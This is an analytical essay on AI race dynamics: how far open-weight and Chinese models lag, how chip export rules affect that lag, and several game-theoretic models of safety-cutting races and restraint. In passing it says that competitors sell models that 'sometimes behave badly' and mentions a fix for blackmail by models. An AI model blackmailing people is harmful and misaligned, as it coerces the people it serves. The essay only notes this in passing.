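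Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the open-weight lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had done better in the meantime. Moonshot had released the model to customers on 23 October, 12 days before the weights, so the company itself was only 52 days behind. The 52-day figure is the relevant one for concerns about Moonshot, and the 64-day figure is the relevant one for concerns about misuse of the downloaded weights.

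Other estimates vary with the abilities they measure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines tests of hacking ability, and AISI has a separate estimate for cyberattacks. *How far behind are open models?* compares tests with public questions to tests with secret ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results on general capability and on assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

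| Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **General capability, October 2025** | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| **General capability, January to May 2026** | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| **Length of tasks** | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| **Cyberattacks, July 2026** | 4–7 months | AISI |
| **Hacking, October 2026** | 6–7 months | Barry |
| **Furniture assembly** | 7 months | Epoch AI |
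| **Tests with public questions** | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| **Tests with secret questions** | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The difference between the last two rows is a reason to distrust the shortest lags. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, and this seems to help makers of open-weight models more than makers of closed ones.

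A short lag in months can also come with a large gap in ability. The four-month lag Epoch AI found in 2026 came with an average gap of 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The lag can be shorter than the gap suggests because the best score rises in jumps. If the leader jumps from 140 to 150 and a follower reaches 141 four months later, the follower is four months behind but still 9 points short.

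The leading closed developers are closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. These comparisons exclude models that laboratories have not released, so the true leads could be longer or shorter.

### Ideas travel more easily than chips

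How fast an advance spreads depends partly on whether it came from a better method or from more computing power. An employee can explain a new training method in a conversation, but a rival that lacks computer chips has to buy or rent them, find the electricity to run them and, if it is Chinese, deal with American export controls.

Kaplan writes that capability gains in recent years have come mainly from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives a case from Kaplan's figures that resembles the jump from GPT-4o to o1. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index with nearly identical pretraining results.

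*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a rival with a sixth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in a year if it learned every new method immediately.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%. At that ratio of roughly seven to one, the same calculation gives a Chinese lag of about 13 months. Most measured lags are much shorter. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad and distilled American models, and American laboratories have to divide their country's chips among themselves and use many of them to serve customers.

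A shortage of chips also makes a copied idea less useful, because many new methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times as efficient in runs a hundred times larger. Sixfold is about 2.6 doublings and 28-fold is about 4.8, so a rival limited to the smaller runs would have received 54% of the gain, measured in doublings, even if it had copied the transformer perfectly on the first day. Today's leading rivals differ in computing power by much less than a factor of a hundred, so they would lose less.

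Laboratories also need chips to discover and test new methods. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### The November 2026 chip rule

The US government has now restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes this as part of a wider campaign in which American AI companies are also blocking methods their Chinese competitors have long relied on.

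Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one of Reuters' unnamed sources said the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later.

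Doubling the time between Moonshot's models would less than double its average lag. If each new model is two months behind on release and the next arrives six months later, the lag grows from two months to eight, for an average of five. With a year between models, it grows from two months to fourteen, for an average of eight. The rule would then add three months to the average lag, and more if the shortage of chips also made each model weaker. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that the gap for Chinese models could reach nine months. These forecasts were made within days of the rule taking effect, and Chinese companies may find other chips or learn to do more with the ones they have.

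### How the share grows with time

Suppose the leader improves by 14 points a year and a rival reaches each level after a fixed lag. Any single advance stays exclusive for the length of the lag, and then the rival has all of it. But a laboratory makes many advances, so it is more useful to ask how much of its total progress since some starting date the rival has matched. After *t* months the leader has made *t* months of progress, and the rival has matched all of it except the most recent part, which is as long as the lag. Once *t* is longer than the lag,

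*s* = 1 − lag/*t*

| Lag | Leader's advantage | *s* after 6 months | *s* after 1 year | *s* after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 3.5 points | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| **6 months** | 7 points | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **12 months** | 14 points | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The share of the leader's progress that the rival has matched keeps rising, even though the rival never catches up. With a six-month lag, that share is three quarters after two years, and the rival is still 7 points behind.

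If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the shares would stay the same but every advantage in the second column would double. Progress may already have doubled at Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the company is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. If so, a rival three months behind Anthropic now trails it by as much capability as a rival six months behind did then.

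Most of the measured lags are three to seven months, which gives an *s* of about 0.4 to 0.75 after one year and 0.7 to 0.9 after two. For a leading closed rival two months behind, *s* is 0.83 after one year.

These figures are upper limits on what the leader gives away, because a rival also makes progress on its own. Suppose the rival would trail by six months if it learned nothing from the leader, but actually trails by three. After a year, spillover accounts for 0.25, the difference between 0.75 and 0.50, and after two years for only about 0.13. If a laboratory gains 10 and gives its one rival a weight of 1, using 0.75 leaves a net value of 2.5, while using 0.25 leaves 7.5. A laboratory that treats everything its rivals achieve as a leak will therefore be much too reluctant to do capability work. Secrecy matters most when the danger is close, because the rival would make most of the same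 progress within a few years anyway.

### What secrecy has cost laboratories

Some laboratories have tried to reduce spillover by publishing less. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Researchers build their reputations on publications, and former staff said the stricter rules had contributed to some departures. Even if such rules slow the spread of ideas through papers, they may help rivals get those ideas faster by hiring the researchers who leave.

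Secrecy also makes a lab harder to check. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually close access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

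That is a legitimate worry for a company that fears a race, but Anthropic has also promised to delay development under certain conditions if AI is roughly doubling the pace of progress. Outsiders now have to judge whether that is happening without most of the best evidence. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to rely on METR's reading of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

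## How the number and closeness of competitors change the risk

A rival that learns a leader's methods becomes more capable and narrows the gap between them. Bostrom objected to open research largely because he thought close races would leave developers no time for safety work, and he had earlier helped build a simple model of such a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can improve its chances of winning by taking fewer precautions.

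### A race that rewards cutting corners

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (completely safe). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

The model has three other variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
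- *e* is their enmity, which runs from 0 (a team does not mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- *μ* is the top of the range from which each team's capability comes, with 0 at the bottom. The larger it is, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the gap between the top two teams. Take a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning would then be worth almost 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so it would cut corners and win. The leader has to go down to 0.4. The second team would then need a safety level just under 0.2 to win, which is worth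 no more to it than the 0.2 it gets by losing. In general,

disaster risk = 1 − gap/*e*

and the risk is zero once the gap is at least as large as *e*.

| Gap between the top two | Risk when *e* = 0.5 | Risk when *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 80% | 90% |
| **0.2** | 60% | 80% |
| **0.4** | 20% | 60% |
| **0.5** | 0% | 50% |

A spillover that narrows the gap can therefore raise the risk sharply. If a leader is 0.4 ahead at an enmity of 0.5 and publishes a method that brings its rival to within 0.1, the risk rises from 20% to 80%, even though nobody's aims have changed.

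Doing capability work has a different effect from publishing it. If the leader develops a method worth 0.2 to itself and 0.12 to its rival, the gap widens from 0.4 to 0.48 and the risk falls to 4%. If the second-place laboratory develops the method instead, it gains 0.2 and the leader gains 0.12, so the gap shrinks to 0.32 and the risk rises to 36%. In this model, a careful leader should keep advancing and keep its methods to itself, while a careful follower should not try to catch up.

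That is too favourable to the leader, because the model ignores when powerful AI arrives. In the model, an advance that brings it two years closer does no harm, but people who want capability work held back object mainly to the lost time. The model also ends when one team wins, so it leaves out any accident that a careless laboratory in third place might cause later.

### More teams and more information

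The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *μ* set to 2 and averages over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| **Only its own** | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| **Everyone's** | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

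Enmity raises the risk in almost every case, and so does adding teams. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1). When *μ* = 2, that is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five.

More surprisingly, information can increase the risk. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A laboratory can be in this position even if it knows its resources well, because it may have no idea how hard the remaining problems are. The risk for such teams is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble by cutting precautions. If they know everyone's, any two teams close in capability both cut precautions.

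More teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and reducing enmity. One way they propose to reduce enmity is to share discoveries, which can also narrow the gap between teams. The risk depends on the ratio of enmity to the gap, so sharing helps only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than the gap. If sharing shrinks the gap from 0.4 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.8 to 0.5, the risk falls from 50% to 40%. If enmity falls only to 0.7, the risk rises to 57%.

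### Laggards that gamble

A close race is not always more dangerous than an uneven one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can wait and learn before they deploy a risky technology. More powerful versions are more likely to win the contest, but also to cause a disaster that harms both sides. As a state learns more, it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely, until it has mastered the technology and the danger is gone.

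A state that is behind may be unwilling to wait. In a simplified example with invented numbers, such a state is sure to lose unless it deploys now. The harm to it is *e* if it loses and 1 if there is a disaster.

| | Chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Chance that nothing happens | Gambles if *e* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Far behind** | 5% | 20% | 75% | 0.8 |
| **Closer behind** | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |

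The second laggard expects to lose 0.2 + 0.5*e* by deploying and *e* by waiting, so it deploys if *e* is more than 0.4. At an enmity of 0.6, the state that is far behind waits and the stronger laggard deploys. If the stronger laggard caught up with the leader, it could deploy something equally powerful at less risk, and would also have a fair chance of winning by waiting.

The same help can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which rival receives it. Bringing a hopeless laggard close enough to gamble is dangerous. Helping a capable and desperate laggard draw level with the leader can make both sides safer, because while it is behind it may gamble, and the leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. When enmity is only moderate, the laggard does not gamble, and a tie is riskier than a gap, as in the earlier model.

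This makes it hard to judge a policy such as the November chip rule. If it puts Chinese companies nine months behind instead of four, they might give up on the riskiest projects or gamble on them, and nobody knows how large a gap would make them switch from one to the other. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results as a general reason to widen or narrow gaps, and think it may be better to reduce enmity. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But when being ahead is very valuable, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap is the right size.

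### Risk compensation

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by doing something more dangerous, which is called risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues found that it could cancel out the benefit of safety research. In one of their examples, enmity is low, at 0.3, and a weaker version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. The behavior of two evenly matched states then depends on how dangerous the powerful version is. The last column below follows from the example's chances of success and learning.

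| Risk each time a state deploys the powerful version | What both states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **21%** | Deploy the weaker version | 9% |
| **16%** | Deploy the powerful version | 17% |
| **6%** | Deploy the powerful version | 6% |

Research that lowers the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16% nearly doubles the chance of disaster, because both states are now willing to use it. If the research lowers that risk to 6% instead, the states are safer than they were at the start.

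Bitter enemies are less restrained to begin with. They may already be using the most powerful AI they have, in which case a safety improvement only makes it less dangerous. So a laboratory that wants to share safety research has less reason to worry about risk compensation when its rival is already reckless than when the rival is holding back for fear of an accident.

Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back partly because they fear terrible mistakes. A modest improvement could persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough to use even though serious risks remained. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes either wait to share their results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or make a less powerful alternative safer so that states choose it instead.

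This is an exception to Bostrom's view that publishing safety findings is "unambiguously good", but it applies only where danger prevents deployment. Competitors already sell models that sometimes behave badly, so a fix for blackmail by models would probably not lead them to sell many more. But a better safeguard against misuse of a hacking model could well lead a company to release that model more widely.

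### When rivals should know how close they are

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research also involves luck, which *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds through a variable called decisiveness, *m*. When *m* is 0, both sides have an even chance of winning whatever they do. The larger *m* is, the more a small lead in performance improves a side's chance of winning.

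| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| ***m* = 1** | 55% |
| ***m* = 6** | 77% |
| ***m* = 20** | 98% |

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to change the result. Decisiveness also affects whether races are safer when rivals know each other's capabilities. Two states that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete, while two that learn they are close may drop their precautions. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge made the race safer when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6, because the first effect was stronger. Above 6, the race was safer if each state knew only its own capability.

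Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing them "like sausages". The United States hurried to build missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information could have made that race less urgent. Information had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the launch of the Sputnik satellite showed Americans that they were narrowly behind. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a satellite programme that he had been content to let run late. These cases are better evidence about the speed of a race than about its safety, because a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

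For AI, the answer depends on what a small lead is worth. Several companies within months of one another have found plenty of customers, so a small lead does not seem to decide much in commercial competition, and published measurements of capability should do more good than harm. But if the first company to automate its own research could stay ahead permanently, a lead of a few weeks might decide the outcome, and news that a rival was equally close to automating its research could be dangerous. That is also when governments would most need companies to disclose their progress. The model leaves out this benefit of disclosure, which was central to Christiano's argument.

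Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each side takes fewer precautions, because they slow it down just as much but affect only half of the risk. With an enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, each side's safety level falls by as much as 45%. AI companies release models whether or not they are in the lead, so this version fits them better than one in which only the winner is dangerous.

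### Why firms join a race they think is dangerous

Snidal found that a rival's relative gain matters less as the number of states grows. Models of AI races give conflicting results on whether more competitors also reduce the danger.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the risk can be highest with two competitors. In his model, developers choose how much freedom to give their AI, and a catastrophe follows if any of them passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Being more cautious than the most reckless developer lowers a developer's chance of winning without making the world safer, so they all end up equally reckless. How reckless they are depends only on the developer who most wants to win.

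If winning is worth little compared with avoiding a catastrophe, each developer is more careful when it has many competitors than when it has one. With many competitors, a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the developer who causes it. If winning is worth ten times as much as avoiding a catastrophe, the pressure to be reckless is greater with five developers than with two.

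Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the opposite in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to be catastrophic. This model seems closer to the choice AI companies face, since they can use the same chips and researchers for either speed or safety.

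Firms keep racing once there are more than a critical number of them, even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet. To see how this can happen, suppose the prize is worth 10 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, whichever firm causes it.

1. If the firm stays out, its rivals have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so it expects to lose 10.
2. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 11%, and it has a one in four chance of the prize if all goes well. It expects to lose 11 and gain about 2.2, for a net loss of 8.8.
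3. Even a firm that was certain to win would expect to lose about 2, because an 11% chance of losing 100 outweighs an 89% chance of gaining 10.

Joining is the better choice, although the firm would prefer that nobody raced. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would harm such firms whether or not they join, so they may as well "hope to be the one that wins". Tan gives a similar explanation in *The Suicide Region* of why the United States and China are speeding up investment when, under ordinary theory, they should delay it. Joining is better only if the firm adds little to the danger. If its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 13%, it would do better to stay out, so a firm has good reason to persuade itself that it adds little.

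The model could also explain why company leaders ask for regulation while spending billions of dollars on the race, since rules that bind everyone would let them slow down without losing. This does not prove that they are sincere, because a firm that wanted only to look responsible or to burden smaller competitors might ask for the same rules.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine several policies:

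- **Consolidation** can reduce the share of resources that goes into speed.
- **Limits on resources**, such as computing power, help when there are many firms. When there are few, more resources can make AI safer, because firms spend enough of the addition on safety.
- **Binding commitments** by one firm to go slower and spend more on safety can lead its competitors to slow down too.
- **A cautious public project** can offer a safer route to AGI and make private firms more careful.

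Each has drawbacks that a model of speed and safety does not capture. Consolidation would give fewer companies more power, which advocates of open models fear, and no government can order American and Chinese laboratories to merge. It is also unclear whether today's industry is above or below the critical number, and therefore whether giving safety-minded laboratories more chips would reduce the danger.

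Another approach is to make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models firms that can promise to give away much of any extremely large profit. In the model, firms often benefit from making this promise, and they make it more often when the competition is more dangerous. But the promise has to be credible, and it doesn't help with a government that fears military defeat more than lost profits.

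### Whom the work strengthens

The models have different implications for a safety-minded actor whose work will help its rivals. The table covers cases in which rivals know roughly how far ahead or behind they are.

| Model | Helps a distant laggard | Helps a close rival draw level | Helps everyone equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Armstrong and colleagues** | Riskier if the laggard is second and the gap falls below *e* | Riskiest, since the leader has no room for safety | No change, because the gap stays the same |
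| **Stafford and colleagues** | Riskier if the laggard becomes able to gamble | Safer if enmity is high and the rival was ready to gamble, riskier if enmity is moderate | Safe if everyone masters the technology |
| **Emery-Xu and colleagues** | Riskier, especially if small leads decide the race | Very risky in a decisive race, much less so if luck matters | No change, because the gap stays the same |
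| **Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues** | Riskier if it adds another serious competitor | No separate prediction | Faster, and safer with few firms but riskier with many |

In the models, helping a laggard that poses no threat yet can create a dangerous new competitor and seldom makes anyone safer. Their results agree most on this case and differ most on a close rival. To apply the models to a close rival, a laboratory has to judge whether that rival would otherwise gamble, which depends on how badly the rival wants to win and how well its present technology works.

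### People playing a race

The models assume that competitors calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a game simulating an AI race for money. They recruited participants online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned the player more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending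 on the group.

Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time from the second round on. The rate was 64% in the group with the lowest maximum risk and 56% in each of the other two. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who liked gambling would choose Unsafe at a different rate from others. They found no evidence for either prediction.

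The rules gave players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, each earned 59 points. A player who chose Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chose Safe would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize, for an expected 99 points even in the 90% group. The models also predict the most corner-cutting in races like this one, where such a small lead is decisive.

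The opponent's previous move had the clearest influence on players. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the last round, a player's odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, for example from a 50% chance to 57%. That result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm the patterns.

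Players in the experiment risked only their own winnings, so they had no shared catastrophe to give them a reason for restraint and no need to fear an opponent's accident. Each played against a single stranger for about ten rounds, with a few pounds at stake. Leaders of AI companies have advisers, reputations and far more to lose, but they face much stronger pressure from investors and governments. The tendency to answer one risky move with another is the finding most likely to apply to AI companies, since people behave similarly in many repeated games.

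## Whether one actor's restraint slows the others

People in the race experiment often responded to one risky move with another. A laboratory considering a slowdown needs to know whether its rivals would slow down too. Two economic models from autumn 2026 reach different results. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Under some conditions, one firm's restraint leads the other to hold back permanently. Gan studies three laboratories that each choose a speed once and keep to it. In that model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less.

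### Two firms that watch each other

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). The safety threshold is the highest capability that carries no danger, and it rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing. If the more capable firm, the leader, goes above the threshold, a disaster could strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which this could happen, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold.

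A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. The ratio of *β* to *α* therefore works much like the relative-gains weight.

Fudenberg and Koh's example sets *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at ½. Their model has no fixed unit of time, but suppose that one unit is ten years. Two firms that pace along the threshold then increase their profits by 5% a year, while two that race increase them by 10% and risk a disaster. The next table shows annual profit growth minus the annual hazard for a firm that is on the threshold and slightly ahead, for as long as it stays ahead. In this example, the hazard is constant above the threshold. The leader faces no hazard while it paces, because a rival that is still behind has not passed the threshold either.

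| The leader | Its rival | Hazard of 3% | Hazard of 9% | Hazard of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paces** | Paces | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Races** | Races | 7 | 1 | −2 |
| **Races** | Paces | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| **Paces** | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 3%, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have no reason to slow down unless they care about harm to other people. At 9%, the leader's payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. It prefers joint pacing to a joint race, but it gains by racing whatever its rival does. At 12%, the leader does better by pacing whatever its rival does, but only until a racing rival overtakes it. After that, the rival's speed exposes both firms to the hazard, and pacing no longer protects the firm that paces.

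The general result uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing one. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can do better by changing its own strategy, and find three regions:

- **Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)**, which is 5% a year here, constant racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the threshold never settle into permanent pacing.
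- **Between that level and (1 − *g*)*α***, which is 10% here, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above (1 − *g*)*α***, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower boundary comes from comparing a joint race with joint pacing. Racing speeds both firms up by 1 − *g*, and each unit of joint progress is worth *α* − *β* to a firm, so a joint race adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to profit growth. The pacing strategy works only if the hazard is at least large enough to cancel that gain. The upper boundary is higher because a leader that slows down alone gives up the full value of its own progress, *α*, while its rival keeps gaining.

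Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because firms that keep to the threshold can then move almost as fast as firms that race. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the boundaries would fall to 2% and 4%, and a 9% hazard would be more than enough to make constant racing irrational.

### What the leader risks by slowing down

Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader waits, sometimes after racing a little further, and once they are level both keep to the threshold. The leader therefore has to give up its lead and trust its rival to stop when it catches up.

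Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the leader is on the threshold and slightly ahead, and the rival would need two years to catch up. The effective hazard is 0.9, or 9% a year if a unit of time is ten years. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader for each unit of its initial profit. If the leader slows down and the rival catches up but keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396. The same formulas give about 0.370 if the rival slows down too.

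By slowing down, the leader thus loses 1.5% if the rival ignores it and gains about 7% if the rival responds. It should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance of a response is more than about 17%. This is much more encouraging than the prisoner's dilemma suggests, but it depends on the lead being small. If the rival needed more than about six years to catch up, the leader would not want to stop and wait, even if it were certain of a response.

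Restraint can also come too late. If both firms are already above the threshold, they face the hazard the whole time they wait for safety research to catch up, and their profits stop growing. With a constant hazard of 9%, two evenly matched firms would race rather than wait unless safety research could catch up within about 15 months.

### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

AI companies often use models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model by letting each firm see its rival's capability only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that the rival can never close, because both are moving at full speed.

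The next table uses their formula with the same numbers as before to find the longest lag at which pacing can survive.

| Annual hazard | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| **5.5%** | 5 months |
| **6%** | 11 months |
| **7%** | 2 years |
| **9%** | 6 years |
| **10% or more** | Any lag |

Secrecy does the most damage when racing is just dangerous enough to make pacing worthwhile. If racing is very dangerous, a firm won't want to race even in secret.

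Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, but it removed from METR's report the evidence that a rival would want when deciding whether to slow down.

The model has two important limits. Its safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they cannot use a pause to do more safety research. It also does not determine whether firms will race or pace when both are equilibria. In that case, public proposals and promises can help by leading each firm to expect restraint from the other.

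### Three laboratories competing for a prize

Gan's model covers the period after AI can automate machine-learning engineering and before it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three.

Suppose each company will be worth 100 if there is no catastrophe, and one of them will also win a prize of 300 for commercial leadership. If the companies are level, each has an expected value of 200. Gan asks how much a month of delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe for the companies to accept it.

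1. Under a common rule, all three arrive a month later. Nobody's chance of winning the prize changes, so the only loss comes from waiting longer for the money. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that is 0.25% a month.
2. A laboratory that delays alone loses the same 0.25%, but its chance of winning also falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%. That is worth 5 out of the 200 it expects, or 2.5%, which brings its total loss to 2.75%.
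3. Its own delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. A month must therefore be worth three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before a racing laboratory will accept it.

These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over the whole period. Removing 8.3% of it would lower a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%. If a month of delay removed 2%, for example, all the laboratories would gain from it, but none would take it alone.

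| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two racing laboratories** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Three racing laboratories** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Four or five racing laboratories** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| **Three, with a prize that does not depend on speed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Three, under the common rule that suits them best** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
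| **Three, under a common rule that adds at most a year** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In Gan's model, each laboratory races harder when there are more laboratories. With two laboratories, a 5.0% reduction in hazard would persuade one to wait a month, but the required reduction rises to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. This is because each laboratory has more rivals to take the prize from, and its own work accounts for a smaller part of the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more firms meant more racing, but they divided a fixed stock of resources among the firms, whereas each new laboratory in Gan's model brings its own.

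### The numbers are a scenario

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the importance of arriving early so that the model would produce that figure. The model's results, the 69 months and the 6%, depend on these inputs.

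They also depend on how much safety researchers learn during a delay. In the baseline, a year of safety research removes about 64% of the hazard at every later level of capability. If researchers learned nothing, a delay would only expose everyone to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down. How much researchers would learn depends on what limits safety research, which supporters of racing and supporters of restraint disagree about.

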